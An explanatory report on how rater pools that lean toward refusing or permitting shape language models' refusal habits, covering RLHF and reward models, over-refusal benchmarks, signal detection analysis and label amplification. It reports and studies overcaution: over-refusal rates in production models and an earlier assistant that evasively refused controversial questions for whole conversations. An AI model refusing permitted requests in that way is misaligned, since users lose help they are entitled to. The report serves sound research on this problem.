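# How one-directional rater leanings shape a model's refusal and permissiveness

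## What does it mean for raters to lean toward refusing or toward permitting?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its first and longest training, on an enormous body of text, gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of declining dangerous requests. Developers add that habit afterwards, largely by showing candidate answers to raters and training the model toward the answers they prefer. A rater may be a person, often a contractor working from written instructions, or another language model. If a question concerns the effects of a particular poison, a rater has to decide whether refusing or answering is better, and people draw that line in different places. A rater pool, meaning all the raters whose labels go into one dataset, has a lean when it draws the line, on average, further toward refusing or further toward permitting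 than some stated reference does.

### From judgements to behaviour

Developers usually train chatbots in the sequence that *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes for a production chatbot at OpenAI. The developer first collects demonstrations, which are example conversations with good answers, and trains the model to imitate them. Raters then create preference pairs by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. The developer uses those pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

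A simple formula usually links labels to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. So if raters choose the refusal in 73% of the pairs for some kind of request, the reward model learns to score refusals about one point higher for those requests, regardless of the developer's policy.

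The reinforcement learning stage then maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

Here β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β pushes the model harder toward high scores. Many papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty, so in those papers a larger β means weaker optimisation. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, uses no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities.

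Both routes take the labels as given. Pairs in which both answers comply carry little information about refusal, so a lean enters mainly through pairs that compare a refusal with an answer, or a guarded answer with a fuller one. Optimisation can then turn a small lean in the labels into a larger one in the model's behaviour.

### Two errors and the tests for them

Crossing the kind of request with the kind of response gives four outcomes, two of them errors.

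| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | correct refusal | under-refusal |
| Harmless request | over-refusal | correct answer |

"Harmful" here means that the model ought to refuse the request under the reference, such as the developer's written policy. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the model ought to answer under that reference, and under-refusal is answering one that it ought to refuse. Some responses only partially comply, such as when a model explains how a toxin affects the body but withholds how to make it. How a test counts these responses can change either error rate.

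*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the harmful-compliance rate as the probability of unsafe content given a toxic prompt. Harmful compliance is slightly narrower than under-refusal, because a harmless reply to a toxic prompt does not count as a failure. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from a single refusal rate over a mixed set of prompts.

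*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test for over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that are minimal edits of safe ones, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%.

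Because writing prompts by hand is slow, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automated the work. A model with few safety restrictions generated harmful requests and rewrote each into five meant to sound risky but be benign. Three other language models then voted on every rewrite, and OR-Bench kept only those that a majority judged safe. It has 80,000 such prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer indiscriminately.

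Current models have little room left to improve on XSTest. Jordan (2026) ran six production models on ten public test sets in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, and they refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. The same models refused 6.2% to 32.8% of prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench and 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts. Among other successors, *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input and reports an average over-refusal rate of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research with 141 prompts, plus 15 that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Researchers still use the older sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, averages over-refusal on XSTest and a filtered part of OR-Bench, counting both direct and indirect refusals.

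Refusal rates can include blocks by a separate classifier, which some providers run to stop requests before the model has finished, or even begun, a reply. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Jordan found that such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Raters' preference labels on the model's answers can explain only the 6.2%.

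To measure under-refusal, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) assembled 440 unsafe instructions in *SORRY-Bench*, ten in each of 44 topics. They count a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology. Over-refusal needs a different measure because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a needless refusal is safe text, so a classifier built to detect harmful content will pass it. Searching for stock refusal phrases can overcount refusals. Jordan found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, when two judge models agreed on only 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Some researchers have dropped the yes-or-no label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for example, includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through partial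 refusal, to shutting the conversation down.

### Noise, disagreement and lean

Raters can depart from a reference in three ways, and only one of them is a lean. A tired rater clicks the wrong button; that is random error. Two careful raters hold different views of what a chatbot should discuss; that is disagreement. A lean is what remains when the slips and the differences of opinion have averaged out. Suppose each rater gives each request a danger score, so that rater i's score for request j is

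s_ij = t_j + b + u_i + e_ij

where t_j is the score under the reference, b is the pool's lean, u_i is rater i's distance from the pool's average, and e_ij is a one-off slip. Averaging over n raters shrinks the last two terms in proportion to 1/√n and leaves b alone. If those two terms together have a standard deviation of 1 and the lean is 0.5, the average of 25 raters is off by 0.5, give or take 0.2. With 2,500 raters it is off by 0.5, give or take 0.02. The larger pool has bought a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

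Majority voting can amplify a leaning. If 60% of the pool would refuse a harmless borderline request, a single rater gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five independent raters 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Agreement statistics measure how consistent raters' judgments are, so they can't detect a lean that all the raters share. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had a language model classify responses under three versions of the judging instructions. Agreement between the versions averaged 0.747, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers caution that all three may share systematic errors. Conversely, a pool split evenly between strict and permissive raters will disagree on every borderline request but may have no overall lean.

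### Sensitivity and criterion

A pool of raters that often chooses refusal might be unusually good at spotting danger or just quick to refuse. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in 1966, separates the two. In its simplest form, each request seems dangerous to the rater to some degree. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the bell curves of apparent danger for the two kinds overlap, and the rater chooses refusal whenever apparent danger passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) gives the standard definitions: sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. When d' = 0, the curves coincide and the rater can only guess.

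Let H be the share of harmful requests that the rater flags for refusal and F the share of harmless requests that the rater flags. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Take a rater with d' = 2 and a threshold exactly at the midpoint, so that c = 0. Each curve then peaks one standard deviation from the threshold. The rater catches 84.1% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 15.9% of harmless ones. Now move the threshold half a unit toward caution. The harmful curve peaks 1.5 standard deviations above it and the harmless curve only 0.5 below, which gives 93.3% and 30.9%.

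| Criterion (d' = 2 throughout) | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| c = +0.5, permissive | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| c = 0, neutral | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| c = −0.5, cautious | 93.3% | 30.9% |

The cautious rater is no better than the neutral one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the cautious rater catches about 9 more harmful requests than the neutral rater and wrongly flags about 135 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is.

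Overall accuracy can almost completely hide such a difference. Cui and colleagues compared human experts with their panel of three models at judging which prompts were safe, and the two were nearly equally accurate, at 94% and 93%. But the experts judged 8% of the toxic prompts safe and the panel 16%, while the panel wrongly rejected slightly fewer safe prompts (4.0% against 5.3%). The formulas give d' = 3.0 and c = 0.1 for the experts, and d' = 2.7 and c = 0.4 for the panel, so the panel was slightly less sensitive and noticeably more permissive.

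Instructions seem to shift mostly the criterion, at least in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and c was lower with the refusal-first prompts in every model. More explicit instructions, especially those with a default for uncertain cases, also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed near 2.4. Developers sometimes shift the criterion on purpose. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT‑6 Astra that it trained the model to adopt a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk.

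The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also helps explain two findings that look contradictory. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between over-refusal and harmful compliance. If models have similar sensitivity and differ mainly in criterion, those that refuse more safe prompts should consistently comply with fewer toxic ones. That relationship can disappear if sensitivity also varies widely, as it does in the second study. On OR-Bench, one model in that study, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still produced unsafe content on 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept both rates below 1%. The studies also define failure differently, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

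### A lean against what?

The setting c = 0 is not inherently correct. If the written policy asks for caution equivalent to c = −0.5, a rater at c = 0 leans toward permitting. The reference also determines which requests count as harmful, so changing it can alter the measured sensitivity as well as the lean. Anthropic defines over-refusal in material on its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and any such definition depends on someone's judgement of what is benign.

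A written policy is the most exact reference available. Mu and colleagues use a content policy to sort requests into categories and a behaviour policy to assign each category a hard refusal, a softer and more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. Such a policy can call for complying with a request to classify hateful text but not with a request to write it. Mu and colleagues warn that annotators may fall back on their personal biases when instructions are vague. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

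A policy is still one organisation's choice, and others may reasonably choose differently. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States, and that some deployers want their models to give legal advice while others consider it too risky. An expert panel could also serve as the reference, but its verdicts depend on who is on it. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge for OR-Bench but left it out because its results were "overly conservative" and agreed less with those of the other models. If they had included it, some prompts now in the set as safe might have been excluded, and refusing those prompts would no longer count as over-refusal.

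Public opinion is a third possible reference point, and it need not agree with either of the others. For example, out of 200 borderline requests, the rater pool might favor refusing 90, the company's policy 70, and a majority of the public, in a survey, 110. The same labels would then lean ten percentage points toward refusing relative to the policy and ten points toward permitting relative to the public. Averaging over topics can also mislead, since a pool that favors refusing too many questions about sex and too few about weapons may show no lean overall. A measured lean therefore means little without both its reference point and the mix of requests behind it.

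## Which groups of human raters lean, and what makes them lean?

The clearest recorded contrast is between people hired to label harmful conversations and people who vote on answers to their own questions. Hired labellers have rewarded refusals of harmful requests, sometimes in a form their employer did not want, while voters have marked down almost every kind of refusal. The two groups had different tasks and judged different prompts, which may explain the contrast as much as differences between the people do.

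### Crowdworkers who rewarded evasion

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic researchers had earlier trained on crowdworkers' preferences. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers' having rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. One stated aim of the paper's new method was to eliminate such responses. The method replaced human labels about harm with a model's judgements based on a short list of written principles.

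Anthropic wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains its objection. By that standard, the crowdworkers were right to pass over answers that helped with the harm, but they leaned toward bare non-answers over explained refusals. The assistant learned to give these non-answers, and it also gave them to questions that were only controversial.

Anthropic's account is a developer's recollection, without a count of labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give figures for HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a numerical representation of text into a few readable features, on the differences between the two answers in each pair. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred,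 after adjusting for length. Answers that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower, and this feature appeared in 9% of pairs.

The same pool leaned toward refusal when a request was violent or illegal but otherwise disliked deflection. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly also lost 14 points and were more common, at 23% of pairs. Most of HH-RLHF consists of ordinary requests for help, which probably explains the difference.

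### Voters who mark refusals down

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on the whole set. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on responses not used in training. It separates refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or law, from refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices. It also identifies disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation and then attempts the task.

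| Type of response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an attempt | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an attempt | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many of the ties presumably come from contests in which both models refused. An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. The raw win-rate penalty for an ethical refusal was 28 points, and it rises to about 37 points after adjusting for which models were competing, the length of each answer and its similarity to the prompt. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment, so differences between the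 prompts could still account for part of the penalty.

A low win rate shows a lean only if voters rejected correct refusals, and many of these refusals were probably incorrect. About 70% of them responded to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. On flagged prompts, ethical refusals won 11% of contests and lost 43%. On prompts flagged for illicit activity, they won 15% and lost 34%. The rest were ties. Voters minded refusals less when a request looked dangerous, but refusals still lost most of the contests that weren't ties. The flag is only a rough guide to whether a refusal was correct, because it identifies sensitive topics rather than requests the model should refuse.

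Movva and colleagues also examined the content of the answers. In their Arena data, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature they found there. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Avoiding sexual or intimate material lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. That effect did not change when the researchers dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal, so some voters must have wanted the content and not just disliked refusals.

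Controlled studies find a similar dislike of refusals outside the Arena. In the user experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants consistently reacted worst to direct refusals, and partial compliance worsened their reactions least compared with a full answer. Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each response was. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in those ratings, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%. Participants judged a refusal much the same whether or not the user meant harm, which suggests low sensitivity to intent in signal detection terms.

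Some pools of non-experts lean differently from the Arena's voters. Participants in PRISM, a project that encouraged people to discuss contentious topics with 21 different models, also disliked it when a model declined to give an opinion, by 14 points in Movva and colleagues' analysis. But they disliked definitive opinions too, by 8 points, and preferred a neutral tone. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares PRISM with Arena votes and with MultiPref, a dataset that combines expert and non-expert ratings. Raters in both PRISM and MultiPref favored less harmful answers and answers that raised ethical considerations, while Arena voters showed roughly no preference for either trait.

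The Arena's visitors had written the prompts and presumably wanted them answered, while many of Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers so that they could report them. Without an experiment that gives both groups the same pairs and the same question, it is unclear whether the crowdworkers were more cautious because of their role or because of who they are. Whatever the cause, the difference poses a risk for developers, who often train on a mixture of public preference datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures can contain contradictory signals about refusal.

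### An audit that found no difference

A recent result seems to contradict the claim that Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured refusals. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF on several traits. They found refusals in about 72% to 73% of both groups and concluded that refusal alone does not introduce strong bias. If that were right, the public data would show almost no preference for or against refusal.

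The 72% figure is hard to believe as a refusal rate. Oprea and Bâra do not describe how they detected refusals. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, and only about 42,500 of them come from the harmlessness part. Even if every answer in that part were a refusal, about 62% of the answers to ordinary requests for help would also have to be refusals to bring the overall rate to 72%. The three example pairs that Oprea and Bâra print contain six final replies, and none of them is an outright refusal. In one, the assistant first doubts that it can do exactly what the user wants, but then suggests a prank.

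A likely explanation is that the detector scanned whole conversations. Oprea and Bâra give the average "chosen response" as 956 characters, yet all six final replies in their examples are under 400. Their table prints each reply with the entire preceding dialogue, which is the same for both sides of a pair. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), who studied the same data in *SEAL*, note that most of the text in each pair is identical. If a phrase such as "I can't" appeared early in a conversation, the detector would then count both versions as refusals, and the two rates would match whatever the raters preferred.

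An auditor who compares overall refusal rates might miss the lean, even with a perfect refusal detector. Suppose that 9% of pairs set a refusal against an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request, as Movva and colleagues' figures suggest, and that raters choose the refusal in 57% of those pairs, a 14-point margin. Refusals would then be only about 1.3 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. To detect a lean, the auditor has to look at the pairs in which only one answer is a refusal.

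Revel and colleagues come closer to such a test by comparing a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score, accounting for what the two texts in a pair had in common. After training, the model placed more weight on the ability to refuse, among other traits, and its reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) tested chatbots and found that three base models refused unsafe prompts much more often after training on HH-RLHF, with refusal rates reaching 61%, 44% and 62%.

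The labels are still noisy. The reward model in Revel and colleagues' study gave the higher score to the rejected text in 26% of pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73%. A minority of pairs carry the signal about refusal, but that signal favours refusing harmful requests, and the audit's matching percentages are not good evidence against that.

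### Differences inside a pool

An average lean can hide large differences between raters. Measuring those differences takes many ratings of the same item, because with only one or two it is impossible to tell whether a harsh rating reflects a strict rater or a dangerous conversation. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides many ratings per item for two sets of conversations between people and a chatbot. In the first set, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. In the second, 173 raters judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset records the raters' gender, age group and racial or ethnic group, and it keeps the full spread of votes, while most datasets keep only the majority's verdict.

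Suppose the share of conversations that raters call unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 points across raters. If 123 raters divide into two groups of about equal size, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this design could detect a gap of roughly 5 or 6 points. Detecting smaller gaps, or gaps between finer groups such as older women from one ethnic background, would take more raters. Having the same people rate more conversations would help much less.

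*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) later applied the design to image generators, with ratings of 1,000 prompts from a demographically varied pool. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, expand DICES with a language model but replace the human raters with three more language models, each given a demographic profile along with the prompt. They report high reliability and low sensitivity to demographics, but because the raters are models, these results cannot show how people with those profiles would vote. They may also have counted ratings as prompts, since their final count of 43,050 prompts, after expansion and the removal of duplicates, is exactly 350 times 123, the number of ratings in the smaller part of DICES.

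Raters' beliefs can matter as well as their demographics. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate the toxicity of 15 social media posts, and a smaller group to rate about 600. They also asked the raters about their political views and attitudes. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A model trained on their labels would learn to be too lenient on the first kind of post and too strict on the second.

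How much such differences move a whole dataset depends on how far apart the groups are and how much the make-up of the pool changes. Ali and colleagues (2025) found that men rated chatbot responses 18% less toxic than women did. A gap of the same relative size would exist if women refused 50% of a set of borderline requests and men refused 41%. A balanced pool would then refuse 45.5% of them and a pool that was 80% men would refuse 42.8%, so even a large change in recruitment would move the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

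Differences between rater pools are much larger than demographic differences. Arena voters penalized refusing by 31 points, while Anthropic's crowdworkers penalized engaging with a violent or illegal request by 14 points. These figures measure different features on different prompts, but no plausible change in the balance of men and women would close a gap that large. Demographic differences matter more when a developer takes a majority vote, because a shift of 3 points can flip the label on requests that already divide the pool. They also matter more within a narrow topic, as with the posts Sap and colleagues used.

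A dataset can also fail to reveal differences that exist. Movva and colleagues estimated how individual raters varied in Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its raters, and found that they split most over formatting, with about 18% preferring paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the majority. The raters may also have disagreed about refusal, but they had little chance to choose between refusing and answering. A single model had written all the candidate answers, under instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differed mainly in content. In PRISM, where the candidates came from 21 models, one answer often engaged with a topic while another declined.

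### Gaps in the instructions, and blame for one kind of mistake

Developers have most often attributed these leanings to vague instructions. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI wrote that unwanted behaviour can arise when the instructions to labellers are underspecified. It named errors in both directions, from giving advice on committing crimes to refusing innocuous requests and hedging too much. Vague instructions therefore don't determine which way raters lean. Raters fill the gaps with whatever seems sensible to them, as the annotators who favoured a US suicide hotline did, and the pool leans if most of them fill the gaps in the same way.

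The wording of a question can make raters lean in one direction. *Constitutional AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response when comparing versions of an earlier assistant. A reply with no content is unlikely to lose that comparison. When the researchers tested the new assistant, they told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent answer if both were equally harmless, and the workers preferred the new assistant to the older ones. Because the assistant and the instructions changed together, this result cannot show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

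Blame can have the same effect as a one-sided question. Suppose a rater thinks a request has probability p of being harmful. If the employer penalises wrongly permitting it by an amount M and wrongly refusing it by an amount F, the rater expects less blame from refusing whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the penalties for permitting a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equal, the rater should refuse when harm is more likely than not. If the first penalty is nine times the second, the rater should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. If nobody ever checks for wrongful refusals, the penalty for them, F, is zero, and the safest policy for the rater is to refuse anything with the slightest chance of harm. Raters can also have an incentive to permit more, for instance when a supervisor scores them on whether users liked the answers they chose.

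Laboratory evidence partly supports this logic. In the classic signal detection experiments, people moved their criterion when the experimenter changed the payoffs, though usually by less than would have earned them the most. The size of the effect among safety raters is harder to say, because it depends on which mistakes supervisors look for, how often they check and what happens to raters who make those mistakes, and these details are usually confidential.

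### Drift and strain

A rater's threshold can also move without any change in instructions or penalties. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this shift. The effect also appeared when people judged threatening faces and research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

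Safety raters could drift in the same way. As a model improves, they see fewer seriously harmful answers, and milder ones may start to look harmful. The pool would then lean further toward refusing when there was less reason to. Levari's experiments are good evidence about human judgement in general, but their participants were not rating chatbots, and research on visual search suggests that rarity can have the opposite effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Looking for one dangerous step in a long technical answer is a similar task, so raters might become more permissive when such steps are rare. Deciding how offensive a joke is seems closer to the task in Levari's experiments.

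Tiredness and distress may also make raters lean. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and validation. They predict that models trained on these raters' labels will lean toward engaging supportively with borderline prompts, such as a message expressing suicidal thoughts, rather than giving a formulaic refusal. The strain could come from rating prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other jobs, since the same contractors may also moderate violent content.

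In their simplest model, the labels shift by the share that strained raters produce multiplied by the change in those raters' preferences. If strained raters produce 20% of labels and their preferences move by 15 points, the dataset moves by 3 points. Shared conditions also make the pool less informative than its size suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 between raters in groups of 200, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much independent information as 48 people. The correlation makes the lean harder to estimate but doesn't change its average size. The two authors chose all of these numbers as illustrations.

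This remains a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence from people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that it would count against their idea if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes in the guidelines. The most direct test would be to check whether a rater's preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but only companies and their contractors hold the individual records needed for this.

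### When the employer moves the line

Raters sometimes change how they judge answers because their employer tells them to. In September 2025, *The Guardian* reported on people who rate Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said the rules had once barred the model from using racial slurs at all, but since February 2025 had allowed it to repeat a slur the user had typed, though not to introduce one. Raters who followed the new rule would have had to accept answers they had previously marked as violations.

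Meta moved in the opposite direction the same year. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document that permitted Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages. The next month *Business Insider* reported that revised guidelines for the contractors who train Meta's chatbots prohibited romantic roleplay involving minors. The reporting on both companies is good evidence that the rules changed, but it does not measure how much the raters' labels changed.

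When guidelines change, labels made under the old rule lean relative to the new one, even if raters now apply the new rule faithfully. A developer who keeps the old labels inherits a lean that no current rater holds. Suppose raters rejected a certain kind of answer 90% of the time under the old guidelines and reject it 20% of the time under the new ones. If 60% of the labels in the dataset predate the change, 62% of the combined labels for those answers will be rejections, and a model trained on them will mostly learn the old rule.

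## How does a lean in the labels become a habit of the model?

The reward model converts the share of raters who preferred a refusal into a difference in score. Reinforcement learning can then turn a 60–40 split among raters into a model that refuses more than nine times out of ten.

### From labels to a reward gap

The usual formula linking scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let P be the chance that a rater prefers a refusal to a compliant answer, and let g be the reward gap, meaning the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that a reward model has to learn in order to match the labels:

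g = ln [P / (1 − P)]

If 60% of the labels on a borderline request favour refusing, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

Suppose that raters who followed the written policy exactly would produce a gap of g₀, and that the pool's shared caution adds the same amount, b, to each rater's preference for refusing. The odds of choosing the refusal are then e^(g₀ + b), and the reward model learns a gap of g₀ + b. We can infer only this sum from the labels. If the policy is neutral on the request, g₀ = 0 and the whole gap of 0.405 comes from the raters' lean, but unbiased raters applying a slightly cautious policy would produce the same labels.

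Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. With n independent labels, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(nP(1 − P)), which at 60% is 0.20 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000. The only lasting effect of random slips is to pull the gap toward zero, which weakens a lean but cannot reverse it. If raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, a true 60% appears in the data as 58%, and the gap falls from 0.405 to 0.32.

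This assumes that mistakes go in both directions equally often, and they may not. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so unreliable judgements in this pool leaned toward permitting. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference between the halves could be an artefact, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points, the study's threshold for inconsistency.

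### From a reward gap to a refusal rate

Let q₀ be the starting model's refusal rate on a request and q its rate after training. If all refusals have one score and all compliant answers another, the reinforcement learning objective reduces to

q × g − (1/β) × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The bracket is the distance from the starting model, by the standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At the best value of q, refusing slightly more often would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

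ln [q/(1 − q)] = ln [q₀/(1 − q₀)] + βg

Training multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(βg). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in a short derivation that the same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β × reward). Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution.

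If a model initially refuses a borderline request 20% of the time, its odds of refusing are 0.25. When 60% of labels favour refusal, each unit of β multiplies those odds by 1.5.

| Labels favouring refusal | Reward gap | Refusal rate at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 68% (majority of five raters at 60%) | 0.766 | 35% | 92% | 99.8% |

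At β = 10, moving the labels from 40% to 60% takes the model from almost never refusing the request to almost always refusing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a much smaller shift, from 50% to 53%, adds 0.12 to the gap. At β = 10, that multiplies the odds of refusing by 3.3, which would raise a 20% refusal rate to 45%.

In the last row of the table, five such raters vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, which nearly doubles the gap. With 101 raters, the gap would be almost ten times as large as with one, and the model would refuse 92% of the time even at β = 1. Majority voting therefore amplifies a lean much as stronger optimisation does, and a developer who uses both gets both effects.

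Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers usually set the KL penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100. They calculate that a β of 10 turns an 80–20 split among raters into a 99.9999% to 0.0001% split in the model's outputs, if the model initially favoured neither answer. This sharpening helps when the minority's labels are mostly mistakes, because it works like a majority vote and filters out the noise. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. But an answer with 40% of the labels is affected in the same way whether it is a mistake, a sincere minority view or the correct answer under the policy.

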